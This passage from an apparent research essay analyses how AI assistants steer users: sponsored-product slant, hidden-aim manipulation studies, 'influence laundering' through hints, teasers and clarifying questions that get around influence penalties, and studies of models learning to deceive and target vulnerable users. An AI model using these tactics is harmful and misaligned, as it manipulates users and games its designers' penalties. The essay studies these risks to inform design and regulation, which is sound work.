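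Knowing more about investing may not protect people. Among investors for whom Fund B was better, 87.7 per cent chose it without advice, but only 48.4 per cent did when the chatbot promoted Fund A. Greubel and colleagues conclude that even people who choose well on their own are vulnerable. But many of these investors may have chosen Fund B just because its percentage fee is lower, which is true whatever the amount. That would also explain why only 28.1 per cent of investors for whom Fund A was better chose it without advice.

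User ratings would not reveal the problem clearly either. On a scale from 1 to 5, investors rated the chatbot's advice 4.08 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

### Ordering the options

Something has to come first in any list, and people may favour it. In the book experiments the effect was small. When sponsored books were at the top, search users chose them no more often than expected by chance, within the margin of error, and chatbot users chose them about 7 percentage points more often. Order might matter more when a voice assistant reads out a single suggestion.

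The order of the options can indicate, at most, which one is best. If the user asked which option is best, the chain-rule split exempts the order's whole effect. The neutral-answer comparison would penalise that effect only if the neutral answer listed the options in a particular order, such as by price. The simplest remedy is to shuffle the options or let the user choose how to sort them.

### Emphasis and tone

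Salvi and colleagues identified eleven ways the chatbots made books sound more or less appealing, and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. When the chatbots were trying to persuade openly, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books, and descriptions of these books were 67 words longer on average. For unsponsored books, caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 points more common, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common.

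Criticism and neglect of other books were more closely linked to success than praise was. A conversation in which only the unsponsored books received caveats was about 21 points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than one that treated the books alike, after adjusting for the other methods. The figure for flat descriptions was about 19 points. Praise showed no significant link, probably because almost every conversation contained it. The chatbots chose their methods as they went along, so these figures don't prove that the methods caused the choices. A reader already leaning towards a sponsored book might have prompted the chatbot to say less about the rest.

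A limited exemption would leave most of this steering unpenalized. The reader asked which book would suit her, so a caveat about a slow opening chapter is relevant, and it may well be true. Checking each sentence for falsehood or manipulation might also find nothing wrong. The slant can be seen only by comparing how the system treats one book with how it treats the others.

Tone can slant an answer even when there is no sponsor. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Of those who read the summaries, 84 per cent said they would buy the product, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the originals. The researchers chose summaries that changed the tone a great deal, so the usual effect is probably much smaller. The underlying paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction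 in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), found such changes in about 22 per cent of summaries, though the models it tested are now old and were mostly small.

A chatbot can also sound more settled on a recommendation than it is. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 replies to real shopping questions. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79 per cent of the replies that recommended products, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini and 2 per cent for Google's AI Overviews. But the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. "If I had to buy just one" suggests a settled judgment, and a user who asks only once can't tell that the next reply might name a different product.

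The neutral-answer comparison can penalise tone, but only if the neutral answer conveys the right degree of confidence.

### Adding claims and options

The chatbots rarely made claims about the books that the catalogue showed to be false, and such claims were only 3 points more common for sponsored books. Plausible claims that the catalogue couldn't confirm, such as praise from critics, were 43 points more common for sponsored books, and appeals to a book's popularity were 33 points more common.

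An exemption that covers relevant reasons as well as conclusions would excuse praise that the system invented and attributed to critics, unless it also required the reasons to be true. Penalising only proven falsehoods would leave most of these claims unpenalised. A stricter rule would exempt a reason only if the system can cite support for it.

An exemption that covers only the question the user asked works best against options she didn't ask about. In another of the flight-booking tests, the user had already chosen an airline and asked the model to buy the ticket. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten, and Grok 4.1 always did. Because the user hadn't asked about other airlines, any change in her beliefs about the sponsor would count towards the penalty. If she had asked which flight to take, the same suggestion would have been exempt.

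### Tailoring the answer to the user

The chatbots in the book experiments told readers that a book matched their tastes 65 percentage points more often when it was sponsored. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so on average they can't have suited readers better than the other books. Readers had told the chatbots about themselves to get help finding a book, but the chatbots used that information to find arguments for the sponsored ones.

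Models also steer some users more often than others. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to well-off users 64 per cent of the time and to poorer users 49 per cent of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74 and 27 per cent. Sparing the people who can least afford the fare is better than sparing nobody, but the well-off users got nothing for the extra money.

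An exemption can't exclude all tailoring, because someone who asks for a book she would enjoy is asking for a tailored answer. The neutral answer used for comparison would have to draw on the same information about her, or the comparison would penalise the system for being helpful. Her request allows the system to use her tastes to decide what to recommend, but not to persuade her to accept a recommendation it chose for other reasons.

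### Hidden aims in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* covers questions about money, work, health, privacy and relationships rather than shopping. Its 1,035 participants in Britain and the United States each picked a question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

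The researchers randomly assigned participants to six versions of the chatbot. Two had a hidden harmful aim, two had a hidden aim meant to benefit people, and two were neutral. One version in each pair used a profile of the participant. The four with hidden aims could also use tactics such as guilt, flattery and false urgency.

The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high for participants whose chatbot had a harmful aim. Across all six versions, beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. That average includes the neutral chatbots, so it does not measure manipulation. Participants gave their second rating straight after talking to the chatbot, so the changes may not have lasted.

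Many of the beliefs were related to the question but didn't answer it. For people who asked whether to start investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Someone could decide to start investing and still distrust risky investments. If the exemption covered only the question, the penalty would therefore still count much of this influence, which makes such an exemption more useful here than in the book experiments. But if the user had said "tell me how I should invest", her view of risky investments would have been part of what she asked about.

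The researchers also ran existing tools for detecting manipulation on the conversations and compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved. The results for manipulative or deceptive tactics had almost no relationship with the size of the change. One general rating of persuasiveness was correlated with it, but only weakly (0.137).

Manipulation may still change beliefs. But honest arguments change them too, and crude flattery can fail, so even a perfect detector of manipulative tactics might not predict how far beliefs would move. A penalty for detected tactics therefore can't replace one for the amount of slanted influence. The tactics are also hard to identify. Two trained people who labelled the same 98 turns of conversation agreed on the tactic only 55 per cent of the time.

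### Penalising slant on a requested subject

Asking about a subject doesn't excuse a slanted answer. When Ana asks which vitamins to take, the system should be free to discuss vitamins, which will change her beliefs about them. But it should still be penalised for any extra change caused by favouring the brand that pays. The separate penalty on falsehood, concealment and manipulation should therefore also cover one-sided answers, even when each statement is acceptable by itself.

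The commercial experiments suggest that slant can be measured without knowing what a neutral answer would be. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they could attribute any excess of sponsored choices to the promotion without knowing which book each reader should have chosen. A designer could similarly give the system the same question from the same user several times, changing only which brand pays. Any difference in how the replies treat a brand is due to the payment, and the designer can penalise the system for it.

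This test can miss steering that every possible sponsor would want. If they all sell vitamins, the system may tell Ana to buy some whichever brand is paying, even though she needs none. The designer must also know the system's aim and be able to change it. A system that learned in training to prolong conversations has no sponsor to swap. For aims like that, the designer would still need neutral answers.

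Disclosure should not restore the exemption, because a label doesn't show that the user has discounted the advice. Labels had little effect in the book experiments. In the investment experiment, telling people that the bank might profit from their choice made no detectable difference, although they did not learn which fund would earn it the money. Companies should still disclose sponsorship, because labels doubled the rate at which people identified the sponsored books, and users can't give informed consent without knowing about the sponsor.

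Leaving less room for slant may help more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight-booking tests on twelve models and found that a short user request for a table removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them, except that the models still recommended harmful sponsored services. A designer could make a table the default reply to shopping questions, though the system would still choose which products and features to include.

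Companies could also keep sponsors out of the answer. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the first ads in AI assistants were mostly labelled and looked separate from the answer, like those below ChatGPT's replies. Salvi and colleagues recommend going further and separating the part of the system that makes recommendations from any commercial objective. Their results support this, since sponsored books gained little from being listed first but a great deal from the chatbot arguing for them.

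## How a system could produce the requests that excuse it

A request exemption lets a system influence users without penalty once they ask, so a system that can get users to ask will score higher than one that waits. A manufactured request is a question the user would not have asked, or would have asked differently, without the system's prompting. Influence laundering means eliciting or shaping requests so that the exemption covers influence the designer would otherwise penalise.

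### What a hint is worth

Suppose a system gains 1 if Ana comes to trust a brand of vitamins, and the penalty weight λ is 1. Her belief would have to move from 0.10 to 0.95, a change of 1.99 nats. There is a 5 per cent chance that she will ask about the brand unprompted. If she asks, she will believe the answer, and the exemption will cover the whole change.

The system could also drop a hint, such as a remark that people taking the same tablets as her often wonder about vitamins. Suppose the hint raises her probability that there is something she ought to know about vitamins from 0.2 to 0.4, and raises the chance that she asks to 60 per cent. The change in her belief incurs a penalty of about 0.1 nats.

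| What the system does | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the brand unasked | 1 − 1.99 | −0.99 |
| Waits for her to ask | 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 |
| Hints, then waits for her to ask | 0.60 × 1 − 0.10 | 0.50 |

Hinting scores ten times as much as waiting. Without the exemption, hinting would be pointless, because praising the brand would score −0.99 whether or not Ana had asked.

More generally, hinting beats waiting whenever

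(q − p) × G > λ × h

where p and q are the chances that the user asks without and with the hint, G is what the system gains from the belief change, and h is the size of the hint in nats. The 1.99 nats do not appear in this condition. Once the user has asked, a large belief change costs the system no more than a small one, so hints are most useful for the changes that the penalty would otherwise discourage most.

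A designer could respond by raising λ, which would not stop the system from answering questions, since exempt answers carry no penalty. With these numbers, hinting no longer raises the system's score once λ passes 5.5. But at that weight, the system would lose 23 points for warning about the gas leak. Raising λ also does little against hints that carry almost no penalty. "Do you take any vitamins?" changes hardly any of Ana's beliefs, and if h is close to zero, no practical λ will make the penalty outweigh the gain.

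The separate penalty on falsehood, concealment, manipulation and slant would still apply after Ana asked about the brand. A system subject to both penalties would have to give her an honest and balanced answer, so laundering would only let it choose the subject. Choosing the subject still gives a system with millions of users a lot of influence, as in the case of the assistant that kept arguing for vegetarianism.

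### How training could find the hint

This can happen without the system intending it or having any concept of an exemption. Reinforcement learning strengthens variations in behaviour that come before high scores. Some replies will happen to end with a remark about vitamins. Conversations with such a remark would score 0.45 higher on average than those without one, so training would make the remarks more common.

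This assumes that the designer scores whole conversations. If the designer scores each reply separately, the hint lowers the score by 0.1 with no gain to offset it, because the reward arrives a turn later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated how far designers can rely on a system to ignore later rewards in this way. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, which for an AI assistant would include the questions users ask. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve the algorithm's performance but the algorithm acts as though it would not.

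Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether such an incentive stays hidden. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 immediately and adds 1 to its reward on the next step. A hint similarly leaves a system slightly worse off now but in a better position on the next turn. The agent is set to value only the current step, so it should never cooperate. In the other test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round.

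Ordinary training methods passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but large populations often failed the tests. Selection favoured learners that had done well over several steps, even though no individual learner was optimising for that. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed in three of five runs even without this selection.

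A company could easily do something similar by accident. It might train its assistant on single replies, then compare several versions over a month and keep the one that earned the most. The comparison would reward hinting even though the training did not.

To counter this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward now to improve the next step then leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes after it. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though in one setting with ten learners they still showed it up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation.

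Krueger and colleagues' general approach is also an alternative to influence penalties. A system with no incentive to change people's beliefs would need neither a penalty nor an exemption. They often prefer this approach because they do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. However, their experiments show that it is difficult to keep the incentive hidden from the system when the training method changes.

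Later work showed that language models can learn indirect strategies of this general kind. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to maximise approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

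Williams and Carroll rewarded user approval rather than user requests, so their experiment did not test influence laundering. But the targeting suggests that laundering could be hard to detect. If a system hinted only to the 2 per cent of users most likely to take the hint, a designer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of missing all of those users.

### Suggested questions

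The most direct way for a system to get a question from a user is to write it for them. Many assistants show follow-up questions beneath an answer, and the user only has to click on one. Perplexity, an AI search company, decided to sell some of that space.

Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, explained the idea in an interview with S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers* (2024). He said that 40 per cent of questions had a follow-up, and that a brand could suggest one. Someone researching handbags might see a question about why Chanel has such an enduring appeal. The answer would be the same as if the user had thought of the question.

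Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions reached American users in November 2024. Goodwin reported in *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions* that Perplexity labelled the questions as sponsored and generated the answers itself. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions* gives an example promoting the job site Indeed: "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?"

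If an assistant with a request exemption used this format, it would be almost pure influence laundering, apart from the label. The sponsor pays for the request and leaves the answer alone, so all of its influence lies in which question the user asks. Checks for slanted answers would find nothing, because changing the sponsor would not change the answer to a given question. The neutral-answer baseline would also give a penalty of zero.

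The wording of the question can add to this effect. The Chanel question presupposes that the brand's appeal has endured, so its possible answers all explain why, and none is that the appeal has faded. The Indeed question likewise leaves out whether the user should be using Indeed.

Perplexity has since abandoned the format. It stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025, according to the research firm EMARKETER, and in February 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had phased out its ads and had no plans to bring them back. Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising* says the company dropped them because it feared that even labelled placements would undermine users' trust. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform* quotes the company as saying, "A user needs to believe this is the best possible answer". EMARKETER also mentions that Perplexity was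 struggling to make money from AI search, so its decision to drop ads is weak evidence about how well sponsored questions influence people.

Uzunoglu's *Amazon is Testing Sponsored Ads in Rufus* (2026) describes an early free test in which Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, answered sponsored prompts such as "Why choose [brand]'s [product type]?" Flywheel's *Amazon rolls out Sponsored Prompts to general availability in the US* (2026) dates the full US launch to March 2026. Rufus has since become part of a combined assistant called Alexa for Shopping.

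According to an Amazon pitch deck described by The Keyword, advertisers would pay when users clicked on these ads. Amazon would earn money whenever a shopper asked a sponsored question, much as the system in the vitamin example gains from being asked. EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon's AI* reports that Amazon also writes the prompts, each of which contains a brand's name. Advertisers can see the prompts and how they perform, but not the conversations that follow.

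The effects so far look modest. EMARKETER describes the early results as poor. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) reports that nearly 20 per cent of shoppers who interact with a prompt continue the conversation about the brand, and that adding prompts to one type of ad raised conversions by 6 per cent. Both figures come from Amazon, which sells the product. Under a literal exemption, the answers in all of these conversations would count as requested.

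### Answers that stop short

A narrow exemption rewards a system for splitting its answers even when it has nothing to sell. When Ana asked whether her medicines interact, the system added 0.75 nats to its penalty by telling her, unasked, that the interaction was severe. Suppose it instead replies, "Yes, and there is something about this combination that most people don't know." Ana will probably ask what it is. If she does, the exemption will cover the explanation, and the system will avoid most of the penalty.

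Experiments show that teasers like this get people to ask. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six companion chatbot apps. Five of the apps replied manipulatively 37 per cent of the time on average, and the sixth, a wellness app, never did. About 16 per cent of the manipulative replies hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

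An experiment with 1,161 Americans then tested whether such replies work. Participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six randomly assigned responses. They could then leave immediately or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's response to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
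| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

The teaser produced more than twice as many messages as any other tactic. Curiosity helped explain its effect, but enjoyment did not. De Freitas and colleagues also read roughly 50 conversations in which people replied to the teaser, and all of them expressed curiosity, often with a question like "Sure what is it?" The farewells were somewhat artificial because the researchers told participants to send them, but random assignment makes the experiment good evidence that a teaser can cause a request.

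A literal exemption would handle "Sure what is it?" very badly. The question is about what the chatbot wants to say, so anything the chatbot might say is a possible answer. Suppose the answer is that a brand of vitamins is excellent, and Ana already thought the brand would probably be good if the chatbot recommended it. Her belief in the brand then rises only because she learns of the recommendation. The chain-rule split exempts a belief that moves only because of the answer, so the system can choose almost any subject and use her trust to change her beliefs about it without penalty.

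Teasers have also appeared in general-purpose assistants. In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT kept ending its answers with them. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reports that some users never received the promised information or found that it did not exist, and that OpenAI may not have intended the habit. Later that month, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to use fewer phrases such as "you'll never believe", according to the news site Particle.news. Nobody has shown that the teasers came from rewarding longer conversations, but the episode shows that a habit that elicits requests can appear in a widely used assistant, and that a company can reduce it once users complain.

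An offer of more help is not always a cliffhanger. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, defines a cliffhanger in its grading instructions partly as "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once". Under that definition, a system can offer to work out Ana's dose if she gives her weight, because it can't calculate the dose without it. But if the system says there is one more thing she should know and doesn't say what it is, that is a cliffhanger, because it could have told her immediately.

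### Clarifying questions

A system can also change what the user asks for by asking questions of its own. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model this mathematically in *Controlling the Conversation*. They treat each clarifying question as a partition, as logicians do with the user's questions. The assistant divides the remaining options into groups and the user picks the group with the highest average value to her, until only one option is left. She cannot judge an option on its own until the assistant presents it by itself.

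Suppose four restaurants are worth 10, 6, 1 and 1 to a user, and the one worth 6 pays the assistant. The assistant could first ask whether she wants one of the first two or one of the last two. She would choose the first pair, which averages 8, and then the restaurant worth 10. But if the assistant shows her the restaurant that pays and asks "Would you like this one, or something else?", she compares 6 with the average of the other three, which is 4. She takes the restaurant worth 6 and loses 4 compared with her best choice.

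Banchio and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows the user's tastes can steer her to any option worth at least the average of all the options, but to none worth less. In this example, it could not get her to choose either of the restaurants worth 1. They also prove that, after answering, she never wishes she had picked a different group, so satisfaction ratings might fail to reveal the steering.

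An assistant that does not know the user's tastes can do much less. Any fixed sequence of questions can fail almost completely for some users. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares an assistant that uses one to a waiter who always starts with the most expensive dish. The assistant's best strategy is to vary its recommendations at random. With n options, this guarantees at least 1/(n − 1) of what a fully informed assistant could earn, or a third with four restaurants. An assistant that remembers months of conversations would know a good deal about the user's tastes and might come closer to what a fully informed one could earn.

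This result comes from a model rather than an experiment, and real users can ask for the full list. Still, the neutral-answer baseline has a gap. The user first asked where to eat, and a neutral answer would have compared all four restaurants. After the clarifying question, she is asking about only one, so a neutral answer would describe only that one. To close this gap, the designer would have to compare the outcome with a neutral answer to her original question.

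Steering users towards convenient questions can be harmless. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a business data system that can answer only questions that fit its templates. If a user types "sales", it asks for details, and if that fails or the user wants something outside its range, it proposes the nearest questions it can answer. The user may end up asking something slightly different from what they had in mind, but the system steers them only because its range is limited, and it gains nothing from what they conclude.

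### Changing users' curiosity, or changing the users

A system that talks to the same people for weeks could gradually change what they are curious about. A series of small hints would also receive a smaller total penalty than one large hint if the designer measures each hint from what the user believed just before it. Raising Ana's probability that she ought to know something about vitamins from 0.2 to 0.4 in one step added about 0.1 nats to the penalty. Doing it in ten equal steps would add about 0.01 nats in total. A baseline fixed at her original belief would count the full change, but it would also count whatever she had learned from other people in the meantime.

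The news simulation in which context swapping failed suggests how this could happen. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic at the top increases interest in it among users of that type. How much the top article interests users also affects how likely they are to return. Krueger and colleagues scored the recommender only on how accurately it predicted clicks, but it could improve its score by making users easier to predict.

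Users' interests changed in every run because the researchers built that into the simulation. But recommenders trained with population-based selection became accurate sooner and changed interests faster and further. Only recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy caused extra change, which suggests that more capable systems may be better at exploiting this route.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) summarises similar work by Evans and Kasirzadeh. In their simulation, a simple recommender learned to alter users' preferences when exposure to opposing views made those users more polarised. Such results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people react.

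There is much less evidence from real chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations with chatbots in which some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages, and over 50 per cent longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. Such messages may simply have been more likely when people were already absorbed in a conversation, so this does not prove that the messages kept them talking. The analysis also did not measure whether users' questions changed. No experiment has yet shown an assistant changing what people ask about over several weeks.

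A system could also attract users who already ask convenient questions. Suppose 60 per cent of vitamin enthusiasts would ask Ana's assistant about the brand, but only 5 per cent of other people would. If enthusiasts make up a tenth of its users, about 10 per cent of all users will ask. If the assistant's manner bores other people into leaving until enthusiasts make up four fifths of its users, 49 per cent will ask. The system's average score per user rises almost as much as it would if it hinted to everyone, without having to hint to anyone.

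In the news simulation, the population usually collapsed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps, and sooner under population-based selection. I know of no evidence that an AI assistant has had this effect.

This route would be particularly hard to police because every enthusiast really did want to ask about vitamins. The system has changed only who is asking, so a designer would have to look for its influence in the makeup of the user base.

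### When prompting is a service

Prompting a question often helps the user. Novices don't know what to ask, and Ana can't ask about drug interactions if she has never heard of them. A pharmacist helps her by asking whether she takes anything else, which leads her to a question she would not otherwise have raised. She is also free to decline an offer of information. Shevelenko made a similar case for Perplexity when he described its aim as helping users ask the next question. The consent argument also supports prompting, since someone who accepts an offer of information has agreed to receive it.

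All this is a good reason not to withdraw the exemption whenever the system suggested the question. But the system still has an incentive to hint rather than tell, because the calculation for the vitamins also applies to a dangerous interaction. If telling Ana about the danger scores −0.99 and hinting at it scores 0.50, the system will hint, and 40 per cent of users in her position will never ask or find out. A pharmacist who knew about the danger would tell her. Prompting is better than telling when the system needs information that only the user has, or when the user might prefer not to know, as with the genetic test.

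A designer can distinguish a service from laundering by asking whether the system would have suggested the same question if it had nothing to gain. If there is a sponsor, the test for slanted answers also works on suggestions. The designer changes which brand pays and checks whether the suggested questions change. Amazon's prompts would fail because each one names a paying brand. Questions chosen for Ana's benefit might include "Do I need vitamins at all?", which no vitamin company would want to sponsor.

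A habit learned in training has no sponsor. For such a habit, the designer could instead penalize the system according to how much it contributed to a user's request. The designer would then need to know how often users would have asked anyway.

Manufactured requests also weaken one of the exemption's main practical advantages, which is that anyone with the transcript can usually see who raised a subject. A hint in the previous message is easy to find, but if the system has spent weeks making Ana curious about vitamins, the transcript of the conversation in which she asks about them may show only that she brought them up herself.

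## Existing rules that treat requested information differently

Regulators have dealt for decades with companies that manufacture requests because they profit when people ask. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets drug companies answer questions about uses of a drug that they may not promote. European Union law lets foreign investment firms serve clients only if the clients approached them first. In both cases, regulators have had to decide what counts as a genuine request, how much it excuses and how to catch companies that fake one.

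### What the exemptions remove

FDA approves a drug for particular uses. Doctors can generally prescribe it for other, off-label uses, but if a company promotes one of these, FDA may treat the promotion as evidence that the company is selling the drug for an unapproved purpose. Doctors and patients still have questions about off-label uses, and the manufacturer often has the most information. FDA has let companies answer such questions since at least 1982, and its *Responding to Unsolicited Requests for Off-Label Information About Prescription Drugs* (2011) recommends how to do so. If a company follows these recommendations, FDA doesn't intend to use the answer as evidence against it. The document isn't binding, and FDA still listed it as a draft in February 2026.

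Under Article 42 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm from outside the EU needs no authorisation to serve a client who "initiates at its own exclusive initiative" the service. Article 61 of MiCA, the EU's 2023 regulation on crypto-assets, creates a similar exemption, which lawyers call reverse solicitation. The European Securities and Markets Authority explains in its *Final Report On the guidelines on reverse solicitation* (2024) that people should be free to use foreign firms if they choose to do so without being solicited.

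The two exemptions leave the person who asks with different levels of protection. A client who approaches a foreign crypto firm gives up the protection of EU authorisation. A doctor who writes to a drug company gives up much less, because FDA expects the answer to be truthful, balanced and non-promotional. FDA's approach resembles the two-penalty rule for AI, because under both, a request excuses raising a subject but not falsehood or slant.

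### What counts as prompting

FDA counts a request as unsolicited only if it comes from someone "completely independent of the relevant firm". A request that the company "prompted in any way" is solicited, and the company loses the protection. Several of FDA's examples closely resemble ways an AI system could manufacture a request.

| What the drug company does | What an AI system could do |
|---|---|
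| A sales representative mentions an unapproved use and invites a doctor to ask for more information | Remark that people taking Ana's tablets often wonder about vitamins |
| A sign at an exhibition announces "Coming Soon, a new use for Product X" | Say there is one more thing she should know, without saying what |
| A website offers prepared answers through a menu of diseases, some of them unapproved uses | Display suggested follow-up questions for her to click |
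| The company encourages bloggers to write about an unapproved use, and their readers ask about it | Get other people or websites to raise the subject with her |

FDA's definition of a solicited question can cover questions the company didn't intend to prompt. Suppose a company asks customers to post videos of themselves using its product, one video shows an unapproved use, and a viewer asks about it. FDA would count the viewer's question as solicited because the company's invitation led to it. A test based on causes suits AI systems better than one based on intentions, since training can make a system hint habitually even if nobody intended it to.

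ESMA's *Guidelines On situations in which a third-country firm is deemed to solicit* (2025) also interpret solicitation broadly and the client's initiative narrowly. Emails, pop-ups, invitations to training courses and even general brand advertising can count as solicitation. A foreign crypto firm may sponsor an international sports competition in which EU athletes compete, but ESMA would then regard it as soliciting EU clients, so it could not use the exemption. Promotion by a paid influencer also counts, but an independent review doesn't if the firm neither knew about it nor helped with it. Purely educational material doesn't count either, unless it directs readers to the firm's website.

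Many respondents to ESMA's consultation thought this went too far and would effectively rule out reverse solicitation. ESMA replied that it did not want to cover advertising that was never meant to reach people in the EU. For the rule to apply, a firm should either intend to reach them or know that it very probably will reach a significant number of them. This makes the rule fairer to firms but harder to apply to AI, because it is unclear what it would mean for a trained system to know that a remark will make users curious.

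The critics' objection would also apply to an influence penalty. If nearly every request counted as prompted, the exemption would cover almost nothing, and the system would go back to not answering people's questions.

A broad definition of "prompted" excludes more genuine requests when more people would have asked anyway. In the vitamin example, 5 per cent of users would ask about the brand unprompted and 60 per cent would ask after a hint. If everyone who would have asked unprompted still asks, the hint caused 55 of every 60 questions, so treating them all as prompted is nearly right. But if half of users would have asked anyway and the hint raised this to 60 per cent, the same rule would deny the exemption to five genuine questions for every one that the hint caused.

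### Showing that the client really asked

Some firms have tried to manufacture evidence that clients requested their services. When the UK's transition out of the EU ended on 31 December 2020, British investment firms became foreign firms under EU law. ESMA (2021) then reported "questionable practices", such as online pop-ups in which clients clicked "I agree" to a statement that any transaction was on their own exclusive initiative. McKee, Whittaker and colleagues (2021), writing for the law firm DLA Piper, explain that under recital 111 of MiFID II, a firm that solicits a client loses the exemption for requested services whatever the contract says.

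ESMA applies the same principle to crypto-assets: "Contractual arrangements or disclaimers cannot supersede contrary facts." Similarly, if an assistant hinted at vitamins and then asked Ana to confirm that she wanted to hear about them, her click would not show that the question was her idea, though she may well have consented to the explanation.

The rules are less clear about who has to prove what. ESMA expects a foreign firm to be able to produce records of its relationship with a client, including whether the client initiated services involving a new product. This puts much of the practical burden on the firm, although ESMA doesn't say that a missing record is decisive.

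FDA's draft also asks companies to record who made the request, what they asked, what the company told them and any follow-up questions. It assigns no burden of proof and doesn't ask the company to record what led to the request. A company could therefore have a complete file on a doctor's letter that doesn't show that a sales representative suggested writing it. The transcript of a conversation with an AI system has the same weakness if the suggestion came in an earlier conversation.

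Regulators therefore need evidence from outside the request. ESMA suggests that national authorities monitor social media, survey consumers about which firms they use, and follow up complaints and whistleblower tips. They can also consult the police and tax authorities. A foreign firm that uses a French or Spanish web address, or tries to rank highly in searches by people in one EU country, leaves public evidence of whom it wants to reach. Belgium's financial regulator has confirmed that it uses the guidelines to look for abuse of the exemption (FSMA, 2026).

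FDA's draft contains no comparable list of detection methods, but some kinds of prompting are easy to recognize without one. If a company advertises a phone number that spells out a word implying that it can provide off-label information, FDA counts every request made through that number as solicited, without needing to find out what each caller was thinking.

### How far an answer may go

The FDA recommends that a company answer only the specific question asked. If someone asks about using Drug X in pregnant patients with diabetes, the company should generally discuss only that group. But if the drug is known to harm the fetus in pregnant patients with arthritis, the company should say so, because the risk is also relevant to pregnant patients with diabetes.

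Under FDA's standard, a system that told Ana her medicines interacted could also tell her that the interaction was severe, because that information bears on the risks of what she asked about. The chain-rule split penalised that addition because severity was a separate question.

The company should also include evidence that casts doubt on the unapproved use. If other researchers have challenged an article it sends, it should also send representative publications that reach different conclusions. Each answer should prominently state that FDA has not approved the use, and include the important safety information and a full list of references. So the company may go well beyond the question, but mostly to add material that makes a sale less likely.

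Copying this into an AI system would be a good way to allow useful warnings without allowing advertisements, unless the system profits from worrying people. It works for drug companies because they usually gain from making a drug sound safer than it is. If Ana's assistant earned money from pharmacist consultations, it could frighten her into one by listing every risk it could find, and the list might look like full disclosure.

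When a question is broad, FDA recommends that the company first narrow it. That would keep a request like "tell me about my medicines" from excusing a speech about vitamins. But it also gives the company some control over what the person asks, and the model of the four restaurants showed how clarifying questions can steer people. To limit this risk, FDA recommends that medical or scientific personnel write the answers, with no input from sales and marketing staff. Salvi and colleagues recommended a similar separation for chatbots after their experiments with sponsored books.

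The answer should also go only to the person who asked. If someone asks about an unapproved use on a public forum, the company may give its contact details and a link to the official labelling, then answer privately. FDA is concerned that a public reply would reach people who never asked. This is a stricter version of the rule that a request exempts only changes to the requester's own beliefs. It would have protected the surprise party, but it would also have stopped Ana's sister from reading the answer in the family chat.

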